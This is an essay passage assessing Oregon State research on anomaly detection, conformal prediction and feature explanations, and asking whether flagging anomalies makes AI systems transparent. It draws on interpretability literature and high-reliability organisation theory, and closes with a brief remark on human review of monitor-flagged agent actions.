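These grades are one researcher's judgement, but he had worked on both detection and explanation for a decade. He gave explanation a D because only basic techniques existed. He gave detection a B, with reservations about data with many features and systems that change over time. Three years later he sounded less confident, telling his audience that existing novelty detection methods perform poorly with deep learning.

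The same 2021 talk also applied conformal prediction to systems that act over many steps. Before a person approves a plan, the system predicts a range for the plan's total reward at each step, and conformal prediction adjusts the range so that it contains the actual value at a chosen rate. This is closer to the half of the grant on reinforcement learning. The guarantee again covers only situations from the same distribution as the training runs, so it does not apply when the system meets something unfamiliar.

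### Larger models

In 2024, Dietterich's main hope was foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. A network trained on only six kinds of object learns just the features that separate those six. A foundation model should have features for wheels, boards and riders, even if it was never trained on a Onewheel, a motorised board with a single wheel. It could therefore represent how a Onewheel differs from a bicycle or a skateboard. That would address the main weakness of familiarity-based detection, though Dietterich warns that the knowledge these models learn may be unreliable.

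Larger models also make the 2018 guarantee harder to apply. It requires a clean sample containing only known classes. These are easy to define when they are 54 groups of insects, but much less clear when a model's training data covers much of the internet. A user could still define the known classes for a particular task, such as the insects in one region, and use the large model only to supply features. The threshold calculation would stay the same, and better features should reduce false alarms. The user would still need a mixed sample, an upper bound on the share of aliens, and some reason to expect future aliens to resemble those in the sample.

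## Whether flagging and explaining anomalies makes an AI system transparent

The Future of Life Institute gave its grant for "robust and transparent" AI, and the alarms for unfamiliar inputs clearly address robustness. An insect classifier that can reject leaves and unlisted species is safer to use, but it is less obvious that anyone can better understand how it works. The Institute's page doesn't define "transparent", so the best guide to what the team meant is a pair of talks from May 2016.

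Both took place in Berkeley, at the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In the programme, MIRI listed the Oregon State project as a topic for the week on transparency. It described the problem as the difficulty of understanding a system's "internal states and reasoning", which makes it harder for people to anticipate what the system will do and to correct its errors. Much of the project has little to do with internal states, so it helps to distinguish between the things that might become visible.

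### Four questions an operator might ask

If the insect classifier's anomaly detector flags a photograph, the operator could ask why the specimen is odd, why this detector flagged it, how the detector works, or whether the photograph is outside what the classifier was trained to recognize. These questions can have different answers. The specimen may be odd because of its long legs, which doesn't depend on the detector, while the detector may have flagged the photograph because of its dark background.

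| Question | Oregon State results that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Why is this point odd? | None directly; other researchers' methods search the data alone for features in which a point stands out |
| Why did this detector flag it? | Sequential feature explanations; the boxes that describe groups of anomalies |
| How does the detector work? | The theory of rare patterns; the benchmark study; the familiarity hypothesis |
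| Is the larger system outside what it knows? | The tests of conformal prediction; the alarms for objects from unknown classes |

The benchmark study shows only the conditions in which each detector does well. The theory and the hypothesis go further by offering reasons for a detector's behaviour.

Active Anomaly Discovery lets an analyst change a detector through feedback, but it doesn't show the analyst any more of how the detector works. Feedback probably makes the detector harder to understand, because plain Isolation Forest counts every cut equally, whereas after feedback each of its thousands of nodes can have a different weight.

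### What Dietterich and Fern meant in 2016

Dietterich (2016), in *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, gave four reasons for wanting transparency: trust, interaction between people and machines, collaboration between machines, and software engineering. To work well with an AI system, a person has to understand what it knows and does not know, what it can and cannot do, and when to trust it. The person also has to be able to predict its behavior, including when it will stop and ask for clarification.

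Everything on this list concerns limits and behaviour, whereas MIRI's description was about the inside of the system. An operator could have everything on the list and still be unable to follow a single step of the computation. In other slides, Dietterich did address the inside of the system. He asked how to ensure that explanations are faithful to a system's actual mechanism, and warned that some of what an AI system learns may have no short description.

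In *Toward Explainable Uncertainty*, Fern and Dietterich set two goals. Systems should "know what they know", which means they give guarantees on their predictions and abstain or offer several labels when unsure. They should also "explain their uncertainty", so that people gain some insight into why a system abstained or gave an ambiguous answer. Fern and Dietterich wanted this insight to help people correct the system, investigate anomalies and build trust.

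They called the set of labels from a conformal predictor the most basic explanation of uncertainty. In one of their examples, a neural network sorts pictures into humans, animals and hybrids. For one picture, its outputs are 0.8 for hybrid, 0.15 for animal and 0.05 for human. A label's nonconformity score is the largest output for any other label, divided by the output for the label itself:

- Hybrid: 0.15 / 0.8 = 0.19
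- Animal: 0.8 / 0.15 = 5.3
- Human: 0.8 / 0.05 = 16

If the calibration examples set the cut-off at 6, for example, the predictor returns both "hybrid" and "animal". This tells the operator that the network's output doesn't rule out an animal, but not which part of the picture led to that result.

A predictor could meet any accuracy target by always returning every label, so Fern and Dietterich also measured ambiguity,

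(labels in the set − 1) / (all labels − 1).

With three classes, a set with one label scores 0, two labels score 0.5 and three score 1. An empty set, meaning the system abstains, scores −0.5. But the predictors almost never abstained in all but one of the tests on unknown classes, and an operator would naturally have taken a single label to mean certainty. The most basic explanation of uncertainty therefore failed on the inputs that the grant was about.

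Fern and Dietterich therefore planned to put an anomaly detector in front of the predictor. The rest of their outline dealt with explaining anomalies. The grant's title may refer to the combination of the two, in which the system abstains because its detector has flagged the input, and a feature explanation shows the operator why. The plan is coherent, but the published experiments tested alarms without feature explanations, and tested feature explanations with no classifier behind the detector.

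### The case for calling it transparency

A sequential feature explanation arguably explains the detector and not just the data. In their slides, Siddiqui and colleagues asked, "Why did the detector consider an object to be an outlier?" They computed the order of the features from the same density that produced the anomaly score, and they rejected methods that would give the same explanation whichever detector had flagged the point.

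Siddiqui and colleagues also accepted a drawback of this choice. If a detector flags a real anomaly for an irrelevant reason, a faithful explanation will put that reason first and may not help the analyst. They considered this outside the explanation method's control. They would have had no reason to accept it if they had cared only about helping the analyst.

Sequential marginal also avoids LIME's reliance on a second, simpler model. With a Gaussian mixture, the detector's own formula gives the exact density at each step. Once all the features are included, this density equals the one the detector used to rank the point.

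If the detector works well, an alarm also gives the operator accurate information about the system's limits. The first item on Dietterich's list was what a system knows and does not know, and an alarm for unfamiliar inputs addresses that directly. Where the open category guarantee applies, the operator also has a limit on how often the alarm will miss an unfamiliar object. People often rely on such warnings without understanding the machine, as when a driver acts on an oil light without knowing how the engine works.

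### What a list of features leaves out

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanations, which concern "what else can the model tell me?" This distinction favours the view that flagging and explaining anomalies does not make a system transparent. Lipton considers transparency at three levels: the entire model (simulatability), its individual components (decomposability) and the training algorithm (algorithmic transparency).

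The Oregon State detectors do well at some of these levels and badly at others. Isolation Forest's procedure is short, and each cut, such as "fewer than 150 pages printed", is easy to read, but nobody can follow a point through a hundred trees in their head. The Gaussian mixtures are even harder to follow. With 100 features, each cloud has 100 means and 5,050 distinct variances and covariances, so an ensemble of 180 clouds contains about 927,000 numbers, none of which appear in the list of features an analyst reads.

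Lipton adds that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques are designed to uncover what a model's parameters do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the three levels, but it calls interpretability an ill-defined concept and changes the meaning of algorithmic transparency. The term there means that people can scrutinise the mathematical process from input to output, which they can do with a Gaussian mixture however many numbers it contains.

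An analyst also cannot tell from an ordered list how unusual the detector rated the point. In the earlier example of the employee with many documents, a short day and a lot of email, the detector had estimated a correlation of 0.9 between documents and hours. Sequential marginal would give the same order for an otherwise identical detector that had estimated a correlation of 0.5.

| Correlation in the detector's model | Explanation | Days at least this unusual, according to the model |
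|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Documents, hours, emails | About 1 in 6 billion |
| 0.5 | Documents, hours, emails | About 1 in 180 |

Such a day should practically never happen under the first model, but every employee should have one or two a year under the second. Yet the analyst would see identical explanations, down to the feature values. Showing the densities along with the features would reveal the difference, and the method has to compute them anyway.

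Cynthia Rudin makes a more general objection in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box completely would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in places. She advises using a model that people can understand instead of a black box. Her objection applies fully to LIME, but only partly to a sequential feature explanation, which leaves out most of the detector without misstating it.

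The benchmark study gives a rough idea of how much following Rudin's advice could worsen anomaly detection. The trivial detector is about as easy to understand as a detector can be, but Isolation Forest's average precision was more than a third higher. That is a substantial difference for an analyst who can check only the top of the list. Someone could probably design a better simple detector, though, so this figure may overstate the loss.

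### An alarm in front of a black box

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs does not make a classifier more transparent. The insect classifier got about one in ten familiar specimens wrong, and an alarm for new species is not meant to catch those errors. When the alarm does not go off, the operator still does not know why the classifier chose one group of insects over another.

In the arrangement that Fern and Dietterich sketched, the alarm need not depend on the classifier, because the detector compares the input with normal data. If the team replaced the classifier with a much better or worse one trained on the same data, every alarm could stay the same. Such an alarm is evidence about the input, and it is evidence about the classifier only on the assumption that the classifier does badly on unfamiliar inputs. That assumption is usually sensible, but a classifier might correctly identify a common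 beetle against a background absent from its training data.

Alarms based on a network's highest logit do depend on the classifier, but if the familiarity hypothesis is right, they go off when familiar details are missing. An operator who takes the alarm to mean "this is something new" will then be wrong when a partly hidden known object sets it off. So even the understanding of limits that Dietterich asked for requires knowing something about how the alarm works.

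Another DARPA-funded project came closer to the usual meaning of a transparent AI system. Oregon State University described plans to train AI players that would explain their own decisions to people in strategy games such as StarCraft. The work could later be applied to robots and drones. Fern said that nobody would use such technologies for critical purposes without some level of trust, and that explanations were an important way to build it.

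Dietterich complicates this argument in his slides. Under the heading "Explanation Paradox", he recalls that buyers of expert systems in the 1980s demanded an explanation facility but never used it. He also notes that people are surprisingly willing to trust a system after only a little experience with it. He suggests that they may overestimate how general its knowledge is, or assume that it works from broad principles rather than thousands of memorised cases. If people trust too readily, explanations that mainly build trust could do harm, which fits the evidence on overreliance among analysts.

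### The argument from the oracle's score

The team's own test of explanations provides a further reason for doubt. Siddiqui and colleagues write the minimum feature prefix as MFP(*x*, *a*, *E*), where *x* is the anomaly, *a* is the analyst and *E* is the explanation. The detector does not appear in the definition. This leads to the following argument:

1. An explanation makes a detector transparent only if it reflects how the detector arrived at its score.
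2. The MFP depends only on the point, the analyst and the order of the features.
3. The best possible MFP belongs to an oracle that chooses features by consulting the simulated analyst and never uses the detector.
4. A good MFP is therefore no evidence, by itself, that an explanation reflects the detector.

If the detector flags the document thief from the earlier example for odd working hours, a faithful explanation might list hours, emails and files, in that order, for an MFP of 3. Someone who had never seen the detector could list files first, because they are the clearer sign of theft, and get an MFP of 1. The second list is better for catching the thief, but an engineer improving the detector needs the faithful one because it shows that the detector found the thief partly by luck.

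The oracle was meant only as a point of comparison, but an ordinary explanation method could exploit the same gap in the MFP. A team could train a classifier on an analyst's past verdicts and use it to order the features, ignoring the detector entirely. With enough verdicts, this would probably achieve a better MFP than sequential marginal.

A better reply is that the team's control experiment gives good evidence that sequential marginal can pick out the features behind a detector's assessment. Siddiqui and colleagues say in their slides that the result of the evaluation depends on how well the detector's density matches the analyst and how well the method computes the explanation. When the team made the detector and the analyst agree by construction, only the second factor remained, and sequential marginal nearly always matched the oracle.

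The reply justifies the method but not the measure. With a real detector, an explanation that is more faithful to the detector can be less useful to the analyst, and the branch-and-bound results suggest this happened. On two mothersets, the search had a worse MFP than the best simple method, possibly because it followed the detector more closely.

The marginal methods assume that the analyst judges points by the detector's density. If analysts did, an explanation could both serve the analyst and reflect the detector. But there would be much less need for transparency, because analysts would already judge each point as the detector does.

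### How to test for faithfulness

Dietterich's slides contain the beginnings of a different test. In them he asks what kinds of intervention an explanation supports, such as pausing the system at one step of its reasoning, or changing a feature or parameter and observing the consequences.

One could test a feature explanation without an analyst by removing its top feature and checking whether the detector still finds the point anomalous. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, if documents are removed, about one day in eight would have a combination of hours and emails at least as unusual, so the flag would disappear. If emails are removed instead, the remaining combination should occur only about once in 7 billion days, so an explanation that put emails first would fail the test.

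Because the dropout methods order features by almost exactly this kind of removal, they might do better on such a test than they did on the MFP. The Oregon State experiments did not include one, so the recommendation of sequential marginal is based on usefulness to a simulated analyst.

Dietterich also imagined letting users edit an explanation, such as by deleting a feature, and asked whether the edits could change the classifier in the right way. A diagram labels the step from classifier to explanation an "approximation" and the step back an "inverted approximation". The group's feedback methods don't allow such edits. An analyst can label someone who prints a lot as nominal, but can't delete page counts from the explanation to make the detector ignore them. The detector has to infer from the label which features to discount.

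The slides list possible measures of an explanation's quality, including whether users are satisfied with it (Dietterich added two question marks), take appropriate action, learn when to trust the system, or can predict what it will do and when it will ask for help. Since studies with people are expensive, he asked whether there were cheaper proxies. The MFP is one, and it comes closest to measuring whether users take appropriate action. It does not measure whether an analyst who has read a hundred explanations can predict what the detector will flag next.

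Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that an evaluation should match the contribution that researchers claim. They distinguish three approaches, which *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) summarises:

- Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task. Doctors might make diagnoses with a system's help, for example, and researchers would compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.
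- Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task, like the invented domain that Siddiqui and colleagues suggested for future trials.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no human subjects and uses a formal measure as a proxy.

The MFP test with a simulated analyst belongs to the last group. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) quotes Doshi-Velez and Kim's view that this approach is most appropriate for kinds of model that "have already been validated". The Oregon State group started with the simulated analyst and left trials with people for later. This was reasonable when no numerical test of anomaly explanations existed, and *Interpretability and Explainability* considers functionally-grounded evaluation best suited to early feasibility studies. But trials with people are still needed to support a claim that explanations make a detector clear to them.

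Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a table with real-world tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and each method's performance as the entries. Researchers could then look for hidden factors that determine which method suits which task, such as the users' expertise. Zhao and colleagues used a table of the same form to choose anomaly detectors. The table for explanations would be mostly empty because so few studies involve people.

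There may be no single measure of transparency. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) notes that the reasons for wanting transparency and its benefits vary with the context, that objective measures are difficult to identify, and that transparency can cause harm. In insider-threat detection, for example, an employee who learns that the detector reacts to page counts could photograph documents instead of printing them. The security team needs to see why the detector flags people, but it has good reason not to show everyone else.

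### The organisation around the alarm

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, considers the software together with the people who use it. The background is a dispute about accidents. In 1984 Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems with enough feedback loops. Other researchers then studied organisations that manage to avoid them, including operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. They found that these "high-reliability organizations" have five characteristics in common:

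1. They study all known failures and near misses, and treat an absence of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
2. They cultivate different kinds of expertise, so that people can offer several interpretations of any event.
3. They always have a small group of people with a deep awareness of what the system is doing.
4. They practise improvising in response to surprises.
5. They let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and they spread news of anomalies widely, in the hope that it reaches someone with the right expertise.

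Dietterich wants people and AI systems to form a combined organisation of this kind, in which the AI systems continuously check their own behaviour, the human team and the environment for anomalies. He lists separately the need for systems whose structure people can understand and whose behaviour they can predict, so by his account a system that detects anomalies still has to become understandable in some other way.

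Sequential feature explanations are meant to let an analyst decide after seeing as little as possible, which fits imperfectly with a high-reliability organisation's reluctance to settle for a simple interpretation. For the employee who prints a lot, it might be better to show explanations from two different detectors and let the analyst consider why they disagree. Dietterich also recommends combining diverse models, but his reason is to reduce the risk that any one of them contains a critical error.

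Dietterich's main example is the use of face recognition by South Wales Police at 15 public events. It led them to 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich did not know the force's procedures, but he thought an organisation could handle this reliably if people checked every alarm, looked for patterns among the alarms and kept the list of warrants accurate.

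Dietterich could not imagine such an arrangement for face recognition in body cameras, because an officer confronting someone believed to be armed has no chance to check whether an alarm is false. The alarm might contain the same information as one at a public event, so better explanations would not solve the problem unless the officer had time to read them. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability.

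He also proposes that AI systems watch the human team for overconfidence, complacency and reduced attention, and have the power to halt operations when they detect these. This would make explanations more important, because people whose work a machine had stopped would want to know why, and would learn little from hearing that their behaviour was unusual.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on the same research for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. If a monitor flags an agent's unusual actions for human review, the reviewer is in much the same position as the analyst with a ranked list. A feature explanation might show which aspects of an action led the monitor to flag it, but it would not show why the agent chose that action. The reviewer would also learn nothing about the actions the monitor did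 not flag.
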